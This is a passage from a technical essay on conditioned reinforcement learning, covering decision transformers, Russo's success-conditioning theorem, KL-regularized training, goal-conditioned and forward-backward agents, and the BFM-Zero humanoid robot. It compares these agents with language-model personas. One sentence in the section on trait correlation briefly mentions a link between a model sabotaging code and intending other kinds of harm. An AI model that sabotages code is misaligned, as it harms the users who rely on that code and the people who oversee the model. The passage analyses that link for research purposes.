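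Later comparisons have been less favourable to the decision transformer. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that a small network trained only on the better episodes matches or beats it on tasks with sparse rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small network given only the current state and the requested return also matches it on most robot tasks, and concludes that the requested return matters more than the transformer.

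Filtering leaves a network with a much narrower range of behavior than conditioning does, a difference that scores alone don't measure. A network that clones the best 10% of episodes is never trained on the rest, while a decision transformer learns from those too and can reproduce that behavior when given a lower target return. Anyone who only wants a good robot may still reasonably prefer filtering.

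The best-known demonstration from 2021 is a toy problem in which an agent must find the shortest path to a goal in a random graph of 20 nodes and loses 1 point for each step. The model was trained on 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, with no examples of skilled navigation, but it produced paths close to the shortest possible. Of these paths, 15.8% did not appear in the training data, so the model had joined pieces of different walks.

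In this example, unlike in the other experiments, the network also predicted which returns were likely from each point. The program tilted that prediction strongly towards high returns before choosing the target, so it could raise the target along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a line of work that also sets the target automatically instead of leaving it to the user, including a multi-game version of the decision transformer that Lee and colleagues published in 2022.

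### Russo's theorem

Reweighting explains what the network does, but it doesn't say how much better the result will be. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, answers this for the case where every episode either succeeds or fails. Let $\pi_0$ be the behaviour policy, $Q(s,a)$ the chance of success after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the average chance of success from that state. Imitating only the successful episodes gives

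$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Suppose the agent uses $\pi_+$ for one action and $\pi_0$ afterwards. Its chance of success is the average of $Q^2/V$ under the old policy, so the relative gain is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{V^2} - 1 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{V^2}$$

Russo calls the right-hand side the action-influence. It is large when the choice of action makes a big difference to success and zero when it makes none. It also equals the distance between the two policies, if one measures distance with the $\chi^2$ divergence:

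$$\chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2$$

The bracket equals $Q/V - 1$, so the sum is again $\operatorname{Var}(Q)/V^2$. In every state, the policy moves exactly as far as it improves.

The theorem is that $\pi_+$ solves a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods, common in reinforcement learning, maximise improvement while staying within a set distance of the current policy. Imitating success does this exactly, without anyone writing down the optimisation. The distance is $\chi^2$ divergence, weighted by how often successful episodes visit each state. The data's action-influence sets the limit, so no engineer has to choose it. Exact conditioning cannot lower the chance of success.

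Russo's two-armed bandit shows how little conditioning on success can change a policy. One lever succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy pulls each half the time, for an overall success rate of 0.5. Among the successes, 49.5% come from the first lever and 50.5% from the second, so the conditioned policy pulls the levers with those probabilities. This raises the success rate by 0.00005, to 0.50005. Always pulling the better lever would raise it by 0.005, a hundred times as much.

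Repeating the procedure does lead the agent to choose the better lever almost every time. Each round multiplies the odds of that choice by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so 230 rounds would bring its probability to 99%. Russo also proves that if the agent collects fresh data after every small training step, conditioning on success becomes the ordinary reward training that the corridor robot went through.

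The formula for $\pi_+$ limits how much conditioning can change behaviour, which is useful for the comparison with personas. Because $Q$ cannot exceed 1, conditioning can multiply the probability of an action by at most $1/V$. If half of the recorded episodes succeed, no action's probability can more than double. A behaviour that is rare in the data can dominate only if success is also rare and that behaviour accounts for much of the success.

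### The link to KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Developers often train language models with a reward and a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty uses the KL divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. Let $\tau$ be a whole episode or answer, $G(\tau)$ its return, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[G(\tau)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

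*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the solution is again a reweighting of the starting distribution:

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{G(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solving the formula for $G$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

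The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. One could therefore reach the same optimum without reinforcement learning by drawing episodes from the starting policy, weighting each by $e^{G/\lambda}$, and training a network to imitate the weighted sample. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for whole agent trajectories.

In the corridor, the drivers earn a return of 8 half the time and 0 the other half. With $\lambda = 2$, a trip to the charger gets $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of a trip to the battery pack, so the robot goes right 98% of the time. With $\lambda = 8$, it goes right 73% of the time. A decision transformer with a target of 8 gives weight 1 to episodes that earned exactly 8 and weight 0 to the rest. Both methods multiply each episode's original probability by a factor that depends on its return, so neither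 can produce an episode whose original probability was zero.

This is only a partial mathematical argument that reward training selects among existing modes. The new weight of a mode is its old weight times the average of $e^{G/\lambda}$ over its episodes. Within a mode, episodes with high returns also gain weight relative to the others, so the mode itself changes. Pure selection happens only if all episodes of a mode earn the same return, as they do for the two drivers.

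*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms only approximate this objective. The formula for $\pi^*$ also reweights everything in the episode, including events that the agent does not control. This is not a problem for a language model, which writes every token of its own answer, but a robot or a gambler cannot make lucky events more likely.

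### Mistaking luck for skill

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a small gambling environment to show the problem. The agent chooses once among three actions. One always gives 1 point. The other two are gambles that sometimes win but lose on average. The data come from an agent that takes each action a third of the time.

Suppose the user requests a return of 1. Among the episodes that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took a gamble whose average return is −2.5. A network that imitates them earns

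$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

More data would not help, because selecting episodes with the target return leaves out those in which the same gamble lost. With the target tuned for the best result, the decision transformer averaged −0.02 on this task, while conservative Q-learning earned the full 1 point. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the decision transformer won a little under 60% of the time, and increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames made no difference.

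Requesting a higher return can lower the average return. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a sure 10 points and a 1% chance of 100. Requesting 100 selects the gamble, which averages 1 point. If the data contain both choices equally often, conditioning on 100 doubles the chance of getting it, from 0.5% to 1%, in line with Russo's theorem, but lowers the average return from 5.5 to 1. The theorem guarantees improvement only in whatever counts as success, and hitting a fixed target is a poor measure of average return.

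Russo tested this with 100 levers. Ninety-nine return 0.5 on average but vary between extremes, and one reliably returns about 0.9. Counting an episode as a success when its return exceeded a fairly high threshold worked better than conditioning that accurately reflects the average return. Once the threshold passed a certain point, the method began to favour the volatile levers, and the average return fell below that of the original policy.

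In some environments, no requested return makes the agent reliably choose the best action. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent has two actions and the only possible returns are 0 and 1. In round numbers, the good action appears in 10% of the data and succeeds 90% of the time, while the bad action appears in the other 90% and succeeds 10% of the time. The bad action is common enough to offset its low success rate, so successful episodes with each action account for 9% of the data. An agent that conditions on success therefore takes each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts, whereas always taking the good action would succeed in 90%.

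Two remedies from 2022 change the signal so that it reflects only what the agent controls. Paster and colleagues sort episodes into clusters, training the sorting so that a cluster's label does not help to predict chance events. They then replace each episode's return with its cluster's average. In the gambling environment, a request for a return of 1 now leads only to the safe action. On 2048, the success rate rises to 81%, and the agent can play at requested win rates from 30% to 80%. Yang and colleagues let the network learn its own signal, with a constraint that removes any information about random rewards and transitions.

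### Requests outside the data

The reweighting formula divides by $P_\mu(g \mid s)$, the probability of the requested return in the data. If nobody ever earned that return from that state, the formula is undefined, and the network's behavior depends on how it extrapolates. Sometimes it extrapolates well. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues got a return higher than any in the data by requesting one. But for one of their robots, they found that requesting half of an expert's return worked better than requesting all of it, because the recordings contained relatively low returns.

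Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a bound on the shortfall. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the environment departs from its usual response at any step, $\alpha$ the probability of the requested return in the data, and $H$ the number of steps. With unlimited data, the average return falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a fully predictable environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the agent achieves the return the user requests, provided the data contain episodes that earned it. This condition can be hard to meet. In one of the paper's examples, the agent takes the better first action only if the user requests a very high return, and collecting even one episode with that return takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ attempts. For an episode of 20 steps ($H = 20$), that is ten billion.

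### Joining parts of different episodes

One recording may have a good first half and a bad second half, while another has the reverse. Methods that estimate the value of each action can combine the good halves, which researchers call stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning on return cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, trace the problem to subtracting rewards from the target return during inference. The first target must be a return that some recorded episode earned, and each later target is that return minus the rewards so far. In a predictable environment, the agent therefore earns a total already in the data. In their toy example, three recorded episodes earn 80, 81 and 75 points. The agent earns 81 with the best choice of target, although combining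 actions from different episodes would earn more.

Their remedy drops the subtraction. At each step, a second network sets the target by estimating the highest return that any recorded episode achieved from the current state. They prove that the result is at least as good as any policy with a conventional target. The shortest-path agent of 2021 could join pieces of random walks because it too chose a new, high target at each point, so its success is weak evidence of what a decision transformer does with a fixed request.

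The decision transformer's inability to stitch together parts of different episodes is a defect in reinforcement learning, but it makes the model a purer case of selection for the comparison with personas. When the requested return is fixed, the agent stays close to recorded episodes. If the target instead always moves to the best available return, the agent builds behaviour that no recorded policy had, and the user can no longer request a different return.

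### Weak response to the requested return

All of this assumes that the network uses the target return. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) examined attention in a decision transformer trained on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot. In the first layer, nearly all of the attention went to state and action tokens and very little to the returns. The robot also received a far higher return than the target, whatever the target was.

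Yang and Zhang tested several versions of the method over a wide range of targets in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) and found large gaps between requested and achieved returns. The gap was worst on HalfCheetah, a running robot, where performance hardly changed with the target. Chen and colleagues had reported in 2021 that HalfCheetah matched the requested returns almost perfectly. The two results are hard to reconcile. Differences in the recordings could partly explain the conflict, since Chen and colleagues used data from an agent's whole training run, which cover a wide range of skill.

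The training loss could explain a weak response to the target. The target helps the network predict the next action only if it adds information that the history lacks. On square 4, for example, the corridor robot's position already reveals the driver, so the target is redundant. Similarly, if a walking robot's recent actions reveal how skilled the recorded policy was, the network can predict the next action well without the target. At test time, the network would then continue the behaviour in its recent history, and the target set by the user would have little effect.

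Researchers have tried several ways to strengthen the signal:

- Tanaka and colleagues gave the returns an attention mechanism of their own, which the network cannot bypass. This cut the gap between requested and achieved returns by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari.
- Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, generate several candidate actions from targets close to the requested one. A second part of the network estimates each candidate's value, and the agent takes the action whose estimate is closest to the request.
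- Yang and Zhang also train a value estimate, and use it to penalise the network whenever a higher target leads to a worse action. On HalfCheetah, changing the target alone then let them control the robot's speed in a task for which they had not trained it.
- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, take the returns out of the sequence and feed them into the state tokens or the network's output. The sequence becomes a third shorter, and scores on the robot tasks improve. Their aim was efficiency and performance, so this is weaker evidence about control.

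Two of these remedies rely on a value estimate, which the original method was designed to avoid. Value estimates can also narrow the range of behaviour the network can produce. Yang and Zhang observe that earlier methods that trained the network directly towards high-value actions achieved good top scores, but the network stopped responding to lower targets.

### The five conditions

A decision transformer learns distinct behaviours if its training data contain them. It learned two from the recordings that were half expert and half mediocre. Most of the other data sets come from a single policy or from one agent at successive stages of training, so the behaviours in them differ mainly in skill. For a running robot, a higher return mostly means more speed, so setting the target return is more like adjusting the speed than choosing between characters.

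Decision transformers have a conditioning signal by design, but it is unreliable without the later remedies. The signal also changes during the episode because the program subtracts each reward from it, so the same behaviour is paired with different numbers at different times.

Coherence is a greater difficulty, because a return only ranks outcomes. Suppose delivery robots earn 20 points per delivery and lose points for time and damage. Careful robots lose 8 points for time and earn 12. Reckless robots lose 3 for time and 5 for bumping into someone on every trip, so they also earn 12, and a request for a return of 12 fits both kinds. In *DT-JEPA*, Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) also point out that episodes with different actions can have similar returns, and they replace the return with a learned prediction of the future. Yang and colleagues warn that one policy may average two very different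 behaviours.

How bad this is depends on what the network sees, the type of action and the loss. A network that sees the history can stick to one style, so a few reckless moves are likely to be followed by a reckless episode, while one that sees only the current state may switch styles at any step. With continuous actions and the squared-error loss, the network may average the styles and produce an action found in neither. For example, if some robots pass a person on the left and others on the right, the average action is to drive straight at the person.

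Trait correlation can also come from the data. Suppose that 60% of the recorded deliveries are careful, 10% are reckless, and 30% come from slow robots that lose 16 points for time and earn 4. Requesting 12 points rules out the slow robots, which raises the careful share to 86% and the reckless share to 14%. Collisions rise from 10% of deliveries to 14%, although the user asked only for a better score. The covariance rule for the skipped safety check gives the same figure when the request replaces the skipped check. A second request, such as a limit on damage, would separate the two styles. Most of the experiments here measured the agent's return but not the other habits that came with it. In a simulated medical task, however, Pei and colleagues found that changing the requested return traded clinical return against the risk of adverse events. Requesting one quantity therefore changed another,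 but two measures are too few to show whether a wider set of habits occurs together.

Theory strongly supports reweighting. Choosing a target reweights the recorded behaviour exactly, at least for an ideal network, and the KL identity implies that ideal reward training would also reweight episodes. But the condition concerns what fine-tuning does to the modes, and there is little evidence on that. Ni and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained agent for new rewards, using a value estimate to guide it, and it adapts after limited practice. Fast adaptation would be expected if the training only shifted weight among existing behaviours, but a network that had already learned in general how a robot's body moves could also learn a new behaviour quickly.

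## Goal-conditioned policies and behavioural foundation models

A goal specifies a particular outcome, such as the box being at a certain spot on the table or the robot being on square 5, whereas a return only ranks outcomes. A behavioural foundation model is an agent that accepts requests more general than a goal. It trains without a fixed task and can then turn a new reward function into a policy with little or no further training.

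### Goals as inputs

A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. The same weights are used for every goal. The corresponding value function $V(s, g)$ estimates the return from state $s$ if the agent pursues $g$, and $Q(s, a, g)$ estimates the return if it takes action $a$ first and then pursues $g$. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced networks that estimate these values and generalise over goals as well as states. It represented the state and the goal as separate vectors, an idea that later methods extended to whole reward functions.

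A common reward is −1 for every step that ends with the goal unmet and 0 otherwise. A goal can specify only part of the state. If the state is a position on a map, for example, the goal can fix the east–west coordinate and leave the north–south coordinate free.

### Hindsight relabelling

With a reward like this, an untrained agent may never see a success. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrate the problem in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular pattern. With 50 bits there are about $10^{15}$ patterns, so random flipping will practically never produce the right one. They address this by relabelling each failed episode with a goal it did reach.

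Suppose the corridor robot has to get from square 3 to square 5. It moves to square 4, back to 3, and then to 2, where it runs out of time.

| Move | Reward if the goal is square 5 | Reward if the goal is square 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 to 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 to 2 | −1 | 0 |

The robot failed to reach square 5, but it did reach square 2, so it can learn from the episode that moving left from square 3 leads to square 2. Relabelling the episode's goal as square 2 is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

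A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits without relabelling, and up to 50 bits with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and lift a box to a point in the air. An algorithm that failed at all three tasks without relabelling solved them almost perfectly with it. Training on many goals sped up learning even when only one goal mattered.

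The new labels resemble a decision transformer's return-to-go, but an agent that learns a value function from them can also combine parts of different episodes. Relabelling also teaches the agent behaviours that nobody chose. For example, if a robot arm's early attempts keep knocking a box to the floor, relabelling trains the arm to put the box on the floor on request.

### Contrastive goal-reaching

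Recent methods do without the reward. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used contrastive reinforcement learning, which turns goal-reaching into a matching exercise. One network maps a state and an action to a vector, another maps a goal to a vector, and the distance between the two determines a score $f(s, a, g)$. Training picks a state that the agent reached later in the same episode as the goal $g$, mixes it with states $g_j$ from other episodes, and minimises

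$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The score thus becomes high for goals that tend to follow from the action, and the policy learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal it has been given.

Most reinforcement learning networks have two to five layers. When Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues increased the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64, performance improved by a factor of two to five on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 in long mazes and more than 50 on tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, and the agent's movements changed too. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target with 4 layers, but walked there upright with 16. In a maze with a wall in the way, it collapsed on the ground with 64 layers, but with 256 it folded forward and levered itself over the wall.

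These are different networks, so they are not modes of one agent. But they all trained on the same kind of goal, which evidently did not determine whether the humanoid would walk or hurl itself. A goal can also leave open what the agent does once it gets there. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an explicit incentive to settle at the goal state, and gets particularly strong results when a simulated four-legged robot navigates mazes.

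### Forward-backward representations

A goal rewards one state or one set of states. To handle any reward at all, an agent needs to know where each of its policies would take it. The successor measure contains this information:

$$M^{\pi}(s, a, s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

It is the expected number of future visits to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. The discount $\gamma < 1$ gives later visits less weight.

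Take a corridor robot that always goes right, with $\gamma = 0.9$. From square 3 it arrives on square 4 after one move and on square 5 after two, so the discounted visits are 1 and 0.9. Arriving on square 4 earns −1 and arriving at the charger earns 9, which gives a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 7.1$. If someone removes the charger, so that both arrivals earn −1, the same visits give −1.9. Nothing needs to be learned again. In general,

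$$Q^{\pi}_r(s, a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s, a, s')\, r(s')$$

These visits belong to a single policy, however, and a new reward usually calls for a different one. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), by Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier, therefore learns a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, and approximates the visits of all of them with two networks:

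$$M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s') \approx F(s, a, z)^\top B(s')\, \rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data that comes from state $s'$. The forward network $F$ represents where the agent goes from $s$, and the backward network $B$ represents $s'$ as a destination. Substituting this into the formula for the value gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s, a) \approx F(s, a, z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[B(s)\, r(s)\right]$$

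The task vector $z_r$ is the average of $B(s)$ times $r(s)$ over the data. Training repeats three steps, none of which involves a task reward:

1. Draw a vector $z$ at random and take a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$.
2. Adjust $F$ and $B$ so that the visits predicted from $s$ equal the visit to $s'$ plus $\gamma$ times the visits predicted from $s'$ under $\pi_z$.
3. Adjust $\pi_z$ towards the action with the largest product $F(s, a, z)^\top z$.

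When a user supplies a reward, the agent computes $z_r$ and follows $\pi_{z_r}$. Touati and Ollivier proved that this policy is optimal for every bounded reward if the factorization is exact and each $\pi_z$ chooses the action with the largest product.

### A reward and its opposite

Two states are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose they are equally common in the data, with $B = (1, 0)$ for the first and $B = (0, 1)$ for the second. A user assigns them rewards of 1 and −0.5. The task vector is

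$$z = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times (1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-0.5) \times (0, 1) = (0.5, -0.25)$$

Suppose also that the agent can choose between two actions, with $F = (2, 1)$ for one and $F = (1, 0)$ for the other. Their products with $z$ are

$$2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-0.25) = 0.75 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times (-0.25) = 0.5$$

so the first action wins. It brings more visits to the good state, enough to make up for some visits to the bad one.

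Now the user reverses the sign of both rewards. The task vector becomes $(-0.5, 0.25)$ and the products become −0.75 and −0.5, so the second action now has the higher product. This example holds $F$ fixed for simplicity, but in the full method $F$ also depends on $z$, because changing $z$ changes the agent's later actions as well as its first one.

The same network can therefore pursue a goal or its opposite with no change to its weights. Given a negated reward, a forward-backward agent looks for the policy that scores lowest on the original reward. If the original reward was for keeping away from people, that policy approaches them. A decision transformer given a low target only imitates recorded failures.

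### Errors in trained networks

The theorem assumes an exact factorization, which real networks cannot provide. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues note in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) that behavioural foundation models produce near-optimal policies only for rewards that are weighted sums of their learned state features. If those features grow too similar during training, that set of rewards shrinks.

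Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that an exact factorization needs vectors at least as long as the number of state-action pairs. A robot's joints can take infinitely many positions, so no finite vector is long enough. With shorter vectors, the error in the estimated value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. Even in an environment with three states and three actions, the algorithm had not converged to the right answer after 100,000 training steps.

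Their own variant learns only which states the behaviour policy visits and improves on that policy once. It scored 24% higher on average across ten sets of tasks, but the results were uneven. A four-legged robot's score rose from 246 to 645, while a two-legged walker's fell from 400 to 379. A family of policies that each improve once on the recorded behaviour can therefore do better than a family that aims for the best policy for each reward.

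Actions missing from the data also cause errors. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Scott Jeen removed every leftward move from recordings of a maze, then asked agents to reach two destinations. The forward-backward agent overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither, while a version that lowers its value estimates for unrecorded actions reached both. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues found that networks trained on a simulated walker predict many negative visit counts, which are impossible. They attribute this partly to such missing actions.

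*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the averaging formula can return a vector far from the best one, even when the family contains a good policy for the task. Some desired behaviours also cannot be expressed as a reward. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with one state and two actions that should use both equally often. A reward can favour one action or be indifferent between them, but it cannot favour an even mix. The paper's method adds a bonus for randomness during training, after which the length of $z$ controls how random the policy is.

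### BFM-Zero

The most developed physical example is a humanoid robot. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, trained a forward-backward agent in simulation and ran it on a Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints. Its task vectors have 256 entries. The agent accepts three kinds of request:

- For a reward function, it averages $B(s)\,r(s)$ over a sample of recorded states.
- For a target pose, it uses $B$ of that pose.
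- For a motion to imitate, it computes a new vector at every step by adding up $B$ over the next few frames.

The simulated tests used 24 reward functions, for tasks such as walking backwards at a given speed, sitting down or raising the arms, and sets of poses and motions. Li and colleagues compared the robot's model with an idealised one that has full information about the body and trains in a simulator with fixed physics.

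| Request | Measure | BFM-Zero | Idealised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Average return, at most 500 | 221.9 | 299.3 |
| Pose | Joint error (lower is better) | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| Motion | Joint error (lower is better) | 1.10 | 1.07 |

The joint error is measured in radians and combines all 29 joints. An error of 1.10 would mean about 12 degrees per joint if it were spread evenly. Rewards were clearly the weakest kind of request. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the tests, because many of the rewards are zero unless the robot gets the behaviour nearly right. On the physical robot, the average error over six motions was 1.14, compared with 0.80 for the same motions in simulation.

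The task vector is linear in the reward, so requests can be combined by adding their vectors. Given the sum of the vectors for "walk backwards" and "raise the arms", the robot did both at once without further training. When someone dragged it to the ground while it was holding a pose with outstretched arms, it stood up and returned to the pose, although its only instruction was the vector for that pose.

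The policy does not simply maximise the requested reward. It maximises

$$F(s, a, z)^\top z + \lambda_D\, Q_D(s, a, z) + \lambda_R\, Q_R(s, a, z)$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_R$ are fixed weights. The term $Q_R$ penalises movements that could damage or destabilise the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit. The term $Q_D$ comes from motion capture, which records the movements of human bodies. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell these recordings from the robot's own movements, and the policy earns more when the discriminator takes its movements for recorded ones. Training episodes also often start from a recorded posture.

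The recordings consist of 40 motions totalling 2.4 hours, including walking, dancing, fighting and getting up after a fall. Training on them makes some behaviours much easier to obtain than others. The robot could perhaps cross a room most efficiently with a gait no person would use, but a policy that adopted it would score lower on $Q_D$. Li and colleagues list the dependence on the training motions as a limitation. When they trained instead on 6.5 hours from another collection, scores on the reward tasks fell, so the content of the recordings matters as well as the amount. BFM-Zero learned without human text, but much of its repertoire still comes from people, which weakens it as an example of what reinforcement learning produces alone.

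### What a goal leaves open

Suppose a household robot has to reach a door. The direct route takes three steps and knocks over a vase, and a detour takes five. With a reward of −1 per step, a well-trained robot breaks the vase every time. The vase is not part of the goal, but the goal still determines what happens to it, because each step is penalised and breaking the vase is not. If both routes take three steps, the goal doesn't determine which one the robot takes, and the choice depends on accidents of training such as the initial weights.

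BFM-Zero provides a real case of such indifference. Li and colleagues computed the task vector for a single arm-raising reward from several different samples of recorded states. The resulting vectors produced visibly different behaviours, all of them attempts at the same reward. The choice of sample also affected performance, even though the user's request was identical in each case. In a model trained on the same 40 motions, vectors computed from the human recordings worked better for ordinary walking, while those computed from the robot's own experience worked better for crouching and turning on the spot.

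The rest of the training determines the aspects of behaviour that the request doesn't specify. In BFM-Zero, the human-like style and the protection of the joints come from $Q_D$ and $Q_R$, which apply whatever $z$ is. These could be called traits of the agent, but because all its modes share them, they are closer to a common constitution than to the character of any one mode. Personas can differ in character, since a language model can play a gentle character and a violent one with the same weights.

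A user can add what the request left out, by asking for the door *and* an intact vase or by penalising damage in the reward, but the user has to think of it first. A request for a considerate persona covers vases, carpets and sleeping children without the user having to list them.

### Vectors between known tasks

In theory, a vector halfway between two task vectors represents the average of their rewards, but it need not produce an average of their behaviours. Suppose the corridor robot starts at square 3 and receives a reward of $w$ for reaching square 5 and $1 - w$ for reaching square 1. It goes right when $w$ is above one half and left when $w$ is below, so its destination changes only once as $w$ rises from 0 to 1. For a request about walking speed, by contrast, intermediate rewards plausibly give intermediate speeds.

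Some requests therefore lie in stable regions like those that *Where is the Mind?* attributes to personas, while others behave more like the thermostat's dial. The space of task vectors contains both kinds of region, and inspecting a vector doesn't reveal which kind it lies in.

Li and colleagues tried halfway vectors on simulated and real robots and describe the results as meaningful intermediate skills, but their evidence consists of chosen examples. They also generated ten-second movements from 1,000 random vectors and compared them with 862 clips of the training motions. Only 26% of the clips were the closest match for at least one random movement. The typical distance from a random movement to its nearest clip was about 1.5, compared with about 0.6 when the robot imitates a clip.

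Most random vectors therefore produce movement that is not in the recordings. The distance doesn't show whether that movement is orderly or confused, since a robot thrashing on the floor would also be far from every clip. The clips' own vectors, however, cluster by type of motion. Assigning each clip to the type with the nearest average vector was correct 78.8% of the time, although this was easier because many clips come from the same long recording.

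Coherence is therefore well supported near tasks people have tested and uncertain elsewhere. The best evidence is that the robot recovered from falls, keeping to one request through situations the request did not describe. But the request was for a posture, and returning to a posture is a much narrower kind of consistency than keeping a character.

### Correlation without character

These agents meet the first two conditions more clearly than decision transformers do. One network can produce a very large range of behaviours, and the signal that selects among them can stay fixed for the whole episode. They do less well on trait correlation.

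A goal-conditioned agent's behaviours correlate mainly because of where things are. If several destinations lie beyond the hall and the vase stands in the hall, seeing the robot enter the hall is evidence about both its destination and what will happen to the vase. Under the covariance rule from the skipped safety check, this is a positive covariance. Moving the vase removes it, but the link between sabotaging code and intending other kinds of harm is harder to remove.

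Forward-backward agents have a subtler form of correlation because their vectors have limited length. If a third state in the two-state example had the same $B$ as the second, no request could make the agent treat the two differently, so penalising one would make it avoid both. Real networks must compress many states into few numbers, so a reward for one state will spill over to states with similar vectors. The user did not ask for this learned correlation, but because $B$ is learned from which states lead to which, the spillover should follow the physics of movement. A request to crouch might also produce some kneeling, but there is no reason to expect it to produce timidity.

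The training procedure also does not link carelessness in one task to carelessness in another. It draws vectors from a distribution the designer chooses, whereas a language model is trained on characters in the proportions and combinations in which people wrote about them. A designer could create such a link by training only on vectors in which a low penalty for damaging one object always comes with low penalties for damaging the others.

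The reweighting condition is awkward to apply because a behavioural foundation model has no $P(z)$ for fine-tuning to shift. The user supplies $z$, so the weights don't favour any mode. Engineers can search for a better $z$ without changing the weights, as Li and colleagues do when the robot carries an extra load, but then the selection happens outside the network. Training the weights with $z$ fixed changes $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ directly, and the effect on other vectors depends on how much of the network they share.

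## Learned skills and skill libraries

A goal has a meaning before training starts because it specifies a state of the world. Agents can also learn behaviours tied to arbitrary labels, such as the numbers 1 to 50, and these labels get their meaning during training. Researchers call the behaviours skills and the labels skill codes.

### Options

Opening a door takes a robot hundreds of motor commands, but for planning it helps to treat the whole thing as one step. An option is a sub-policy packaged for this purpose. It consists of:

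- an initiation set, the states in which the option can start;
- a policy $\pi_o(a \mid s)$, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a termination function $\beta_o(s)$, the probability that the option stops in state $s$.

For the corridor robot, the option "go to the charger" might start on square 2, 3 or 4, always move right, and stop on square 5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that an ordinary action is an option that lasts one step.

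*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) surveys methods for learning options. Many methods let every option start anywhere and stop after a fixed number of steps, which leaves only the policies to learn. One network can represent all the policies as $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, with the skill code $z$ as an input. Each option can also have its own reward. For example, a door-opening option might earn a point for an open door even if the robot's task is to fetch coffee.

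Options make learning faster but leave the agent somewhat less flexible. If the door sticks and needs an unusual push, a fixed door-opening skill may fail where a policy that chooses every motor command would succeed.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

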